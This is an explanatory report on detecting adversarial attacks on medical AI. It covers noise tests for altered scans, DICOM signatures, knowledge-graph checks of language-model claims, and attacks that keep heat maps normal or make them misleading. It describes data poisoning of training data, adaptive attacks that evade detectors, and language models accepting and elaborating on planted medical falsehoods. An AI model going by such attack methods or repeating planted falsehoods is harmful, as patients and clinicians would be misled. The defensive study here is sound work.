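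In an invented example, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.08. A genuine X-ray showing pneumonia scores 0.91 without noise and 0.88 with it, so it passes. An altered X-ray of healthy lungs scores 0.73 without noise and 0.30 with it, so the software flags it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that predictions for altered scans moved back towards the original class in almost every case, so when there are only two classes, the score with noise also suggests what the model would have predicted before the attack.

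The test takes nine runs of the model per scan, compared with about 50,000 for ML-LOO.

### Why noise spares the anatomy

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska attribute the effect to the relative size of the noise. Noise of 0.03 is small compared with the differences in brightness across a chest X-ray, but three times as large as a perturbation of 0.01. They measured how much the noise changed each one using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. After they added noise, the score was 0.837 for the X-ray and 0.137 for the perturbation, treated as a separate image.

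The earlier linear model shows that size cannot be the whole explanation. Noise of 0.03 is more than seven times as strong as the perturbation in that example, but its random changes to the 50,000 pixels nearly cancel. With weights of 0.01, the noise would typically move the score by 0.01 × 0.03 × √50,000, or about 0.07, so the altered image's probability of disease would stay close to 73%. Noise leaves the effect of the perturbation intact in a linear model, so the test would hardly ever catch this attack.

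In a deep network, the response to one pixel depends on the others. An attack fits its perturbation to the network's response near one particular image. Adding noise moves the image slightly and changes that response, so the attack's many tiny pixel changes no longer all push the output in the same direction. A patch of pneumonia covers thousands of pixels, and the network has learned to recognise such patches in many different X-rays, so the patch's exact pixel values matter much less.

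Ma and colleagues provide some support for this account. They moved medical images in small steps along attack directions and found that the model's error rose far more steeply than for everyday photographs. They attributed this to using very large networks for fairly simple medical tasks. An altered scan may therefore lie in a narrow region of wrong answers, so that slight noise is enough to move it out, although neither study tested this directly.

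Part of the effect may come from stopping each attack once the model changed its answer. Many altered scans therefore probably ended up with probabilities not far past 50%, where predictions move most easily. A shift of 0.2 in the score takes a probability of 50% to 55%, but one of 95% only to 95.9%. Stopping early cannot explain why the predictions moved back towards the right answer, since random shifts would go both ways. But it is unclear how well the test works when the model is sure of its wrong answer, as it was in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments.

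### The best result and the average

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets, each reduced to two classes, healthy and diseased. One has 5,856 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. Another has 3,200 photographs of the retina covering 46 conditions, and the third has 7,023 brain MRI images with and without tumours. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. On unaltered images, the models correctly classified about 99% of the brain MRIs, 91% to 94% of the chest X-rays and 89% to 91% of the retinal photographs.

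Of the four attacks, FGSM alters an image in one step, BIM and PGD alter it in many small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reverses the model's answer. BIM and PGD changed the answer for 93% to 100% of images, and FGSM for 71%. DeepFool changed the answer for 99% of images on two of the models but only 62.6% on InceptionV3.

The table gives the share of altered scans flagged, followed by the false-positive rate, averaged over the four attacks.

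| Model | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Across all 36 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the test caught 94.8% of altered scans and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. The "up to 99.8%" in the abstract is the detection rate for the best single combination, DeepFool against ResNet50V2 on brain MRI. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM against the same model on retinal photographs. The highest false-positive rate was 5.9%, also on retinal photographs.

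These are good results for such a simple method. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also tried an established detector, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a scan's internal features lie from those typical of its class. It was less accurate than the noise test on every model and raised more false alarms.

The averages depend on which scans the researchers counted. They left out scans that the model had misread before any attack, and attacks that failed to change the answer. For ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, they also report detection rates with failed attacks included: 93.8% for the 557 scans that the model had originally read correctly, and 86.1% for all 624 test scans. Missing a failed attack does the patient little harm, so the higher figures are a fair guide to clinical danger. The lower figures are more useful to a security team that wants to know whether somebody is tampering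 with files.

The choice of noise level also makes the method look better than it is. The researchers tried five levels between 0.01 and 0.05 and report results for the best one. The best level was 0.01 against DeepFool, which makes smaller changes than the other attacks, and between 0.02 and 0.05 against the others, depending on the model and the type of scan. A hospital would have to choose a level without knowing which attack to expect.

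### Three hundred false flags

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans and somebody has altered one of them. The test will probably catch it, but it will also flag about 300 genuine scans, which is 3% of the other 9,999.

If 100 of the 10,000 are altered, the test catches about 95 and wrongly flags 297, so about a quarter of its flags are right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

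where s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and π the share of scans that are altered. With the average rates from the study, half the flags are right only when about one scan in 33 is altered. An insurer might see that many among claims it already suspects, but a hospital should hope not to see it among its own scans.

Nobody knows what share of scans are adversarial. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments. A hospital therefore cannot calculate how likely a flag is to be correct, but it can easily estimate how many flags it would get. A department that reads 300 scans a day would get about nine false flags.

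If one scan in 10,000 is altered, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be right. The study tested too few genuine chest X-rays to show a rate that low. Even if the test had flagged none of the 624, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.5%.

The false-alarm rate could also rise after installation, because the threshold is set using clean images of a particular quality. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured this for a different detector, outside medicine. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector still flagged about 5% after the researchers added weak random noise, but 17.5% after strong noise, even though the noise had not changed the classifier's answer on any of those images. A low-dose scan or an ageing machine might have a similar effect, so hospital staff would need to check the threshold against their own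 scans from time to time.

### What a radiologist could do with the flag

The flag could read, "The diagnosis changed when slight noise was added." This explanation is faithful because it describes the calculation that triggered the flag. The software could also show the evidence, such as "Pneumonia, 73%. With slight noise added, 30%." A radiologist could see that this change is a problem without knowing how neural networks work, and could repeat the test by pressing a button.

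The reason given for a flag doesn't explain why the diagnosis was unstable. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska point out that scans near the model's decision boundary are more sensitive to noise, even when unaltered. Their results support this. Among chest X-rays that ResNet50V2 classified correctly, the false-positive rate was 1.8% when its confidence was high and, if the threshold was the same throughout, about 7% when its confidence was lower. A flag on an unaltered scan will therefore often mean that the case was difficult for the model to classify.

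A radiologist who doesn't know which explanation is true can still act sensibly by setting the model's answer aside and reading the scan unaided. This is good practice for a borderline case anyway, so some of the 300 false flags would be of some use. But false flags take up time and can also cast doubt on correct diagnoses, as every false flag did in the main experiment, which included only scans that the model had read correctly.

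The absence of a flag does not mean the diagnosis is correct. The chest X-ray figures imply that, with a constant threshold, the test flagged only one or two of the 67 unaltered scans that the model misread. A model that relies on chest drains, for instance, can give the same wrong diagnosis with or without added noise.

The researchers propose using the model only when it is confident, and report that detection can then reach 100%. In their chest X-ray results, the strictest cut-off kept 429 of 624 scans, with 98.0% detection. The AI would give no help with the other 195, nearly a third, including the cases where a radiologist might most want a second opinion.

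Showing all eight noisy results could help radiologists tell a borderline scan from an altered one. Noise should push the prediction sometimes one way and sometimes the other on a borderline scan, but towards the same answer nearly every time on an altered scan. The published method reduces the eight results to a median, which loses this information. Displaying them all would be easy, but no one has tested whether radiologists could interpret them, and the study involved no clinicians.

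### Easy attacks and informed attackers

The high detection rates fit a 2019 finding by Ma and colleagues that attacks on medical images were easier to carry out than attacks on everyday photographs, and also easier to detect. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 cut the accuracy of their chest X-ray model from 94% to between 0% and 2%. Attacks on everyday photographs often needed changes eight times as large. A simple detector trained on the network's internal features had an AUC above 0.98 against every attack on all three of their datasets. When the researchers trained it on one attack and tested it on the others, its AUC was 1.00.

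They did not take this as proof that hospitals were safe. They advised caution about any use of the standard attacks to evaluate medical models, because those attacks ignore anatomy. Ma and colleagues had already used three of the four attacks in the noise study, so the new results confirm that these attacks are easy to detect but add little about attackers who try to avoid detection.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the strengths of their method. Elsewhere they claim only that a noise-resistant attack is difficult to create, because noise destroys information. They report no experiment with an attacker who knew about the test, so they give no evidence for the stronger claim.

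Similar methods have a poor record. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) found that five published defences for medical imaging failed against informed attackers. The noise test was not among them and might do better, but after so many failures, developers of a new defence should have to show that it works. Levy and colleagues recommend that researchers attack their own defences and publish the results.

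Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their method works less well against a patch, a visible object added to the image, because slight noise hardly changes the patch. They argue that a person can easily see a patch on a radiological image. That is true only if the person views the altered file, which they would not if someone changed only the copy sent to the AI platform.

### Signing the file

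Levy and colleagues think hospitals should rely less on detectors and more on ordinary computer security. Antivirus software has to classify files that a stranger may have written from scratch, but a hospital controls a scan from the moment its own machine records it. The hospital can encrypt its network traffic, keep its systems up to date, and check whether anyone has changed the file.

A digital signature makes that check possible. The scanner computes a hash of the image, encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds, and stores the result in the file. The AI platform decrypts the signature with the matching public key, computes its own hash of the image it received, and compares the two. An intruder who alters the pixels could replace a plain hash, but cannot produce a valid signature for the altered image without the private key.

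The flag would then read "The pixels in this file are not the ones the scanner signed." This reason is as faithful as the one the noise test gives, and much more specific. The signature check does not depend on which model the hospital uses, the model's confidence or how the attacker chose the perturbation. It also has no built-in false-positive rate, because an unchanged file always gives the same hash. But legitimate processing such as resizing can break the match, so the platform has to check the signature before any such processing.

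DICOM, the standard format for medical image files, has included digital signatures since 2001. DICOM (2024) describes a creator signature for verifying that the pixels have not changed since the machine made the image. DICOM (2026) also describes an authorization signature, which shows that the pixels are the same ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image. If the AI platform checked the authorization signature, it would catch an image altered after approval.

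Few hospitals can use these features, however. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, reported that most imaging machines did not support signatures, and the DICOM standard does not require manufacturers to add them. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the security specialist Desjardins also complains that manufacturers leave out most of DICOM's security features. Eichelberg and colleagues describe one remedy, a small computer between the scanner and the archive that signs each image as it passes, though the signature can only show whether the image was changed after that point.

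Signatures are also easy to remove. In a hospital where only some scanners sign their images, a file without a signature looks normal. Desjardins wants software to warn the recipient when a signature is missing or fails the check. That would work well once every scanner signs its images. Until then, the warning would appear on many genuine files, and staff would face the same problem as with the noise test.

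Signatures on old scans are also difficult to maintain. They typically last only a few years, because computers get faster and cryptographers find weaknesses in older methods. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to sign a whole archive again each time, and discuss dated certificates from a trusted third party as an alternative. The DICOM standard (2026) still permits the hash function MD5, while noting that MD5's inventors advise against it, and lets each site decide how to issue and check the certificates that identify a signer.

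Even a valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. Like a plain hash, it does not protect against a mark on the equipment. It also does not stop an intruder who controls the scanner or show whether the diagnosis is right. The creator signature's minimum list of signed fields omits the patient's name, so a hospital that fears swapped identities would have to add it. DICOM's *Supplement 41*, which introduced signatures, called them only a "first step" towards checking images over their lifetime.

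Watermarks are the main alternative to signatures. They hide a code in the pixels, which makes them harder to remove but slightly degrades the image. Eichelberg and colleagues add that no standard exists for watermarks, and that a neural network trained on both marked and unmarked scans might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America recommends both watermarks and signatures, with each signature linked to the technologist and attached when the machine captures the image.

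Neither measure helps with a scan that has no valid signature or watermark, such as one from an old archive or another hospital. The noise test can still check such a scan, since it needs only the image and the model.

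## Checking a language model's medical claims against a knowledge graph

An adversarial change to a clinical note can be an ordinary sentence that is false. A language model that summarises the note may repeat the false claim, and a doctor who reads only the summary has little reason to doubt it. Some researchers try to catch such errors by checking the model's output against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes".

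### False advice in a discharge note

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested how often language models accept false medical statements and published the results in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes. One such recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The researchers also used 140 false health claims from online forums and 300 short clinical cases. They asked each model whether the text contained incorrect medical information.

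Sources differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's own press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. The correct figures are almost certainly 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, which appear in both a detailed summary, *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, and a Lancet commentary reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

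The models accepted the false content about 32% of the time when the question was neutrally worded. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. An interview in The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* gives a slightly higher figure for notes, "almost 47 per cent". Since the question told the models to look for errors, these results are also a reason not to rely on a language model alone to check medical claims.

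Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. The Reddit myths circulated widely, so the models may have seen rebuttals during training. The simulated cases also had a low acceptance rate, although physicians had checked that they were realistic. A cleaner test kept the claim the same and changed the wording around it. According to Science-Based Medicine, an endorsement from a "senior clinician" raised acceptance only from 32% to 35%.

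Differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while the small model Gemma-3-4B-it accepted about 64%. Models trained for medicine often did worse than general ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how often a model rejects true statements, so a model that called every text false would have scored perfectly. One medical model, MediPhi, scored 0% because it refused to answer nearly every question.

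Models can also elaborate on a falsehood. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. Six models treated the invention as real and expanded on it in 66% of their answers on average. A prompt reminding the models that the information might be inaccurate cut the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The average reduction was a third, though Klang describes it as cutting errors "nearly in half" in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Because the reminder goes to the model, it doesn't show the doctor which detail to doubt.

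### From a sentence to a flag

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied falsehoods that get into a model during training by adding medical misinformation to the Pile, a large public training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8% and left scores on standard tests unchanged. TechSpot's *Medical misinformation AI training data poses significant risks* reports that attempts to repair the model afterwards, including prompt engineering and further training, did not work.

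When a model has been poisoned, the doctor's question is still genuine, so Alber and colleagues screened the model's answers instead. A false claim in an answer looks the same whether it came from the training data, a planted sentence or an ordinary error.

Suppose a model writes, "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes and reverses chronic kidney disease." The first half is true and the second is invented for this example. The software first picks out the medical terms: metformin, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. It then turns each claim into a *triple*, which consists of a concept, a relation and another concept:

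- metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes
- metformin – treats – chronic kidney disease

Next it converts the terms to the standard names in the graph, so that "adult-onset diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" count as the same disease. It finds the first triple in the graph but not the second. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) explains that the method marks a claim it cannot verify as potential misinformation. A clinician might see this:

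> Metformin treats type 2 diabetes and **reverses chronic kidney disease**.
>
> *Unsupported claim: the knowledge graph has no link "metformin – treats – chronic kidney disease".*

The doctor can look up metformin in a drug reference and see that severe kidney disease is a reason not to prescribe it. A radiologist has nothing comparable to look up when using the noise test or an attribution-based detector, because unstable predictions and unusual attribution patterns are facts about the model rather than medicine.

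The explanation is also faithful, because the missing link triggered the flag. But a missing link does not show tampering, or even that the claim is false. A developer could improve the flag by including what the graph does contain about the two concepts, such as a link recording that metformin is unsafe in severe kidney disease.

### How many flags would be right?

NYU Langone, the hospital where Alber's team works, reports that the method caught 91.9% of the malicious content from the poisoned models. Hackaday gives the size of the test as 1,000 passages. The review reports an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that combines sensitivity, also called recall, with *precision*, the share of flags that are right:

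F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged every passage would have 100% recall, but if only one passage in ten were harmful, its precision would be 10% and its F1 18%.

The review gives precision as 81.3%, which would make F1 86.3%. If the F1 and recall figures are right, precision was about 80.3%, and for every 100 harmful passages in the test, the method flagged 92, along with about 23 harmless passages.

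F1 also depends on how common harmful passages are. If half of the test passages were harmful, the method wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, only about 4% of the flags would be right in a hospital where one passage in 100 was harmful. The test may have had a different mix, but the published F1 would not reflect any such fall in precision.

Another method shows why comparing F1 scores can mislead. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits answers into single facts and checks each one. Medical experts rated the results on four sets of questions. F1 was 60% to 71%, because the system caught only about half of the false facts on three of the sets. But it correctly passed 96% to 100% of the true facts, and 66% to 100% of its flags were right. False facts were rare in these tests,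 with hallucination rates of 2% or less. A busy doctor might prefer this system despite its lower F1, although it would miss many errors.

### When the graph has no entry

A graph compiled last year contains no link for a treatment that researchers proved effective last month, so Alber and colleagues' rule would flag a true claim about the treatment just as it would an invented one. The label "unsupported" at least keeps the doctor from reading the flag as proof of an error.

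Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, replaced the yes-or-no lookup with a score. Their system, FAITH, uses GPT-4o to extract the triples and UMLS, a medical database with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships, to check them. It finds the shortest path between the two concepts in a claim and calculates

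score = S / [ Σ e^(100 × PR) / u + 1 / u′ ]

S measures how close in meaning the links on the path are to the claim's relation. The sum has one term for each concept along the path. In each term, PR is high if the concept has many connections, and u measures how closely the link leading to the concept is associated with the claim's relation. The last link has its own value, u′. A long path therefore scores lower than a short one, especially if it runs through a very general concept such as "disease".

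For example, let S be 0.9 and let every u be 1. A direct link has no intermediate concepts, so it scores 0.9 / 1 = 0.9. If the path runs through one concept that contributes 1.5 to the sum, the score falls to 0.9 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.36. A new treatment might still score above zero if it is indirectly connected to the disease.

If UMLS does not contain one of the terms, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This avoids unfairly penalizing claims about new drugs, but an answer about an invented disease, the kind of falsehood that Omar and colleagues tested, could also keep a good overall score. A hospital would do better to show the clinician unverifiable claims separately.

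Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, use the graph mainly as a second opinion. Their system checks answers that a language model has written from retrieved medical documents. One part estimates the probability p that the documents support a claim, and another gives the claim a graph score s between 0 and 1. The system combines the two only if p is above 0.7 and s below 0.3:

combined score = σ( β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s) )

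The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and β sets the weight of the documents. In all other cases the system uses p alone. In the paper's example, a model generates the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved documents do not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction, so p is 0.93. The graph score is 0.05 and the combined score is 0.18, so the system marks the claim as unsupported. The graph's weight, inferred from these scores, is about three quarters.

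Ji and colleagues compared a smaller graph focused on drugs, which covered 62.7% of the pairs of concepts in the claims, with a larger one that covered 94.2%. They report that the system labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted without a graph, 34.2% with the smaller graph and 25.2% with the larger, and attribute the difference to coverage. A graph with gaps probably creates false contradictions, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the two graphs also used different scoring methods and only the larger had the rule about when to combine scores. For one of the three language models, the smaller graph also halved the contradiction rate instead of raising it, from 20.7% to 10.4%.

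The graph's reliability also depends on the type of claim. When the graph changed the verdict on a drug's side effects, the change was correct 72% of the time, but it worsened the verdict on 23% of general lifestyle claims. The false advice in the Mount Sinai study included drinking cold milk and avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, so a graph might be least reliable on the sentences that the models most often accepted. A strict lookup would probably flag the cold milk advice, but it might also flag harmless advice about food and drink that is missing from the graph.

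Frequent updates would help a knowledge graph cover new findings. *MedKGent* (2025) describes a graph that changes over time as software extracts relationships from medical abstracts and gives each a confidence score. The graph contains 156,275 concepts and nearly three million links. Faster updating also leaves less time to find errors before they enter the graph. NYU Langone mentions a fabricated study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia. If a study like that entered the literature used to build such a graph, the graph could support the false claim.

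### What a triple leaves out

A triple leaves out much of the sentence it came from, and the most dangerous omission is the word "not". If the software reduces "Metformin does not treat type 2 diabetes" to "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes", it will find a match in the graph and pass a false sentence. It would also flag the correct statement that metformin does not treat chronic kidney disease, because "metformin – treats – chronic kidney disease" would have no match.

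Zhou and colleagues address part of this problem by comparing the meanings of relations, since "indication" and "contraindication" can link the same drug and disease. They compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. Opposites often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two relations agree. The main experiments did not test negated sentences separately.

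Doses and conditions can be lost in the same way. "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes" matches the graph even if the dose in the original sentence was ten times the usual one. An adaptive attacker could exploit this by changing only the dose.

The method is less sensitive to style than language models may be. When Zhou and colleagues reworded each answer ten times while keeping its medical terms and relationships, the scores typically varied by about 1.4% of their average. This test did not include rewording meant to confuse the program that extracts the claims. In FAITH, that program is a language model, so instructions hidden in the text might affect it.

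A general knowledge graph also contains nothing about individual patients. It may confirm that penicillin can cause an allergic reaction, but not that Mrs Jones is allergic to it. *CuraView* (2026) checks generated text against the patient's own record, and points out that several well-known medical language models have no mechanism for doing so. This check could catch a potassium result that the model invented, but not one that somebody had planted in the record, because the generated text would match the record.

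The two checks therefore suit different attacks. Checking against the graph may catch false general advice in a genuine record, such as the cold milk, while checking against the record may catch a medically plausible but false statement about the patient. If the record contains a plausible false result, both checks will miss it, and someone would have to compare the record with the laboratory's own system.

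Neither lookup detects what a model has left out. If a summary correctly states that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, but omits the warning about a dangerous interaction, every sentence in it would still pass. *Prevalent knowledge omissions* describes finding such gaps by comparing the triples extracted from a text before and after a model rewrites it. If the original links a disease to factors A and B and the new version links it to B and C, the model has omitted A and added C. The doctor could then see a list of missing facts, but someone would have to decide which ones matter, since a summary is supposed to leave things out.

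### A false link in the graph

All of these flags depend on the graph being correct. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of errors by altering their graph at random. Performance fell when they deleted 20% of the concepts or added 20% more links, all of them incorrect.

Random damage to the graph poorly represents what an attacker would do. In the metformin example, an attacker could remove the flag by adding just one link, "metformin – treats – chronic kidney disease", and the doctor might take the missing flag as confirmation. Every other claim would get the same verdict as before, so average accuracy would hardly change. A digital signature on each approved version of the graph could reveal later tampering, just as it does for a scan, but not an error that was already there when the publisher signed it.

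Such errors are likely when language models build the graph. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* gave four models the same instructions and the same 9,978 abstracts about a type of cancer treatment, and got four different graphs. It also tested a consensus approach, which combines the models' results. Agreement between models can remove one model's misreadings, but it does not protect against false abstracts.

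Whether the system flags a claim or marks it as supported, it should show the source and date of the knowledge graph entry it used. A doctor can then decide how much to trust a surprising claim whose only support is a single recent abstract.

### Where clinicians and graphs disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH's scores with the judgments of 20 UK clinicians, each with at least five years of practice. Each clinician graded five answers to medical questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between their grades and FAITH's scores was 0.696, higher than for any of the other automatic methods. The scores accounted for just under half of the variation in the grades. Because the test had only 16 questions, the true correlation could be noticeably higher or lower.

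For an explained flag, finding the right sentence matters more. When a clinician thought an answer contained an error, the researchers asked for the most incorrect claim and compared it with the one FAITH selected. Precision was 0.65, recall 0.59 and F1 0.62, so FAITH missed about four in ten of the claims the clinicians picked. In 83.6% of the answers, the clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, but a doctor who has to check five claims in a short answer might as well read all of it carefully. Some of the disagreement may come from the clinicians, since experts can reasonably differ about which of several errors is worst.

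Ji and colleagues also compared their system with the judgments of two human annotators. They report that, on claims where the graph had changed the verdict, the annotators agreed with the combined system 69.8% of the time and with the version without a graph 63.4% of the time. These figures cannot both be right as described, because they add up to more than 100% and a human label can match at most one of two conflicting verdicts. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the comparison provides little evidence that the graph helps.

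Both studies measured the software against correct answers supplied by people. Neither measured whether doctors who see a claim marked as unsupported in a summary will look it up, ignore it, or trust the unmarked sentences too much.

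## Heat maps that mislead under attack

A radiologist who doubts a model's diagnosis can check the heat map, and a strange map should prompt a second look. An attacker can defeat this safeguard by making the model produce a normal-looking map for a wrong diagnosis or a false map for a correct one, or by altering the model so that its explanations conceal what it does. Heat maps can also mislead without an attack.

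### How software draws a heat map

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how steeply the model's output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter:

mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the model's output for the diagnosis and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.001 changes the output by 0.00002, the slope is 0.02, which is the pixel's value on the map. The software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. The map often looks grainy because neighbouring pixels can have very different slopes.

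Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns an image into a set of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight:

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where y is the network's raw score for the diagnosis. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

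map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a cloudy-lung pattern has a value of 4 in one cell and a weight of 0.5, and a rib-edge pattern has a value of 3 in a different cell and a weight of −0.2. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 2 for the first cell and −0.6 for the second. The negative result becomes 0, so only the cloudy patch appears on the map.

In a DenseNet-121, the heat map's grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 X-ray. The software enlarges and blurs the grid before laying it over the scan, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

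### A wrong diagnosis with a normal map

Standard attacks scatter the highlighted areas of a heat map, and Watson and Al Moubayed's detectors relied on that side effect. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the tool that draws the map could avoid this scattering.

The tests began with 1,000 everyday photographs, two image classifiers and four map tools. Two of the tools were a plain gradient map and CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The other two were MASK, which looks for a small area that lowers the prediction score when replaced with noise, and RTS, a separate network trained to draw maps. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 96% to 100% of the images, with an average confidence of at least 98%.

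The heat maps hardly changed when the images were altered. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and altered images' maps by dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either. They counted an overlap above 0.5 as plausible, and the average for all four tools was higher than that. The average for MASK was 0.65, compared with 0.21 after a standard attack.

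The researchers then attacked a model that won a 2018 competition to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions. The model classified about 82% of unaltered photographs correctly. After the attack, the overlap was above 0.62 for every tool, and the researchers could not tell the maps of the original and altered photographs apart by eye.

A normal-looking heat map is no evidence that an image is genuine, so clinicians cannot rely on the map to spot an attack, though a strange map is still a reason for suspicion. A dermatologist would learn especially little from a normal map, because the lesion usually sits in the middle of the photograph and the map highlights it whatever the diagnosis.

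A normal-looking map may be worse than none. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attacker can use an explanation to convince an expert that a wrong answer is right. The danger is greatest in difficult cases, where the expert has no firm view or has already made the same mistake. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on doctors.

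#### Why the map can stay the same

Zhang and colleagues blame a gap between the prediction and the explanation. Each map tool captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour, so an attacker only has to keep that aspect normal. To show how wide the gap is, they chose a wrong answer and an arbitrary map, such as a randomly placed rectangle, and made images that produced both. The network still gave the wrong answer at least 99% of the time.

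In the linear model from the beginning of the report, the slope of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, whatever the image. The untouched X-ray at 27% and the altered one at 73% therefore have identical gradient maps.

Some methods are harder to fool in principle. For each pixel, integrated gradients averages the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference image to the patient's image, then multiplies it by the difference in brightness. The resulting values add up to the difference between the two outputs, as Shapley values do. An attack that raises the probability from 27% to 73% must therefore change the values by at least 0.46 in total. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of this kind but warn that it may be too loose to prevent an attack. Spread evenly over 50,000 pixels, a change of 0.46 is less than 0.00001 per pixel. Nobody would see that on a coloured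 overlay, though a detector that works from the numbers might still pick it up.

#### Several maps, or a map and a detector

An image altered to fool one heat map method often fails to fool another. When Zhang and colleagues aimed their attack at the gradient map, the CAM map changed about as much as it did after a standard attack. A hospital could therefore generate several kinds of heat map for the same image and check whether they conflict.

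But attribution methods also disagree on genuine inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A radiologist would see disagreement all the time. An attacker who knew which tools the hospital used could also target all of them at once.

A detector helps only against an attacker who does not expect it. Zhang and colleagues tried feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and flags it if the model's prediction changes. With slight blurring, it caught about 99% of the altered images whose maps looked normal. When the attacker adapted to the detector, feature squeezing caught 17% of the images aimed at MASK and 3% of those aimed at RTS, and the maps still looked normal. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise test works similarly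 but uses random noise instead of blurring, so its detection rate might not fall as far.

### A right diagnosis with a false map

An attacker can also change the heat map without changing the diagnosis. According to Babadi and Karimipour's *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), teams led by Ghorbani and by Dombrowski showed in 2019 that imperceptible changes to an image can substantially alter its attribution map without affecting the prediction. Babadi and Karimipour imagine a model that correctly reports pneumonia while its map highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray. The radiologist might then reject a correct diagnosis, and software that monitors the model's accuracy would not detect the problem.

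A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The second term adds a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01. Its effect on the slope is much larger, because the slope of a ripple depends on its height multiplied by its frequency, here 0.01 × 1000 = 10:

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

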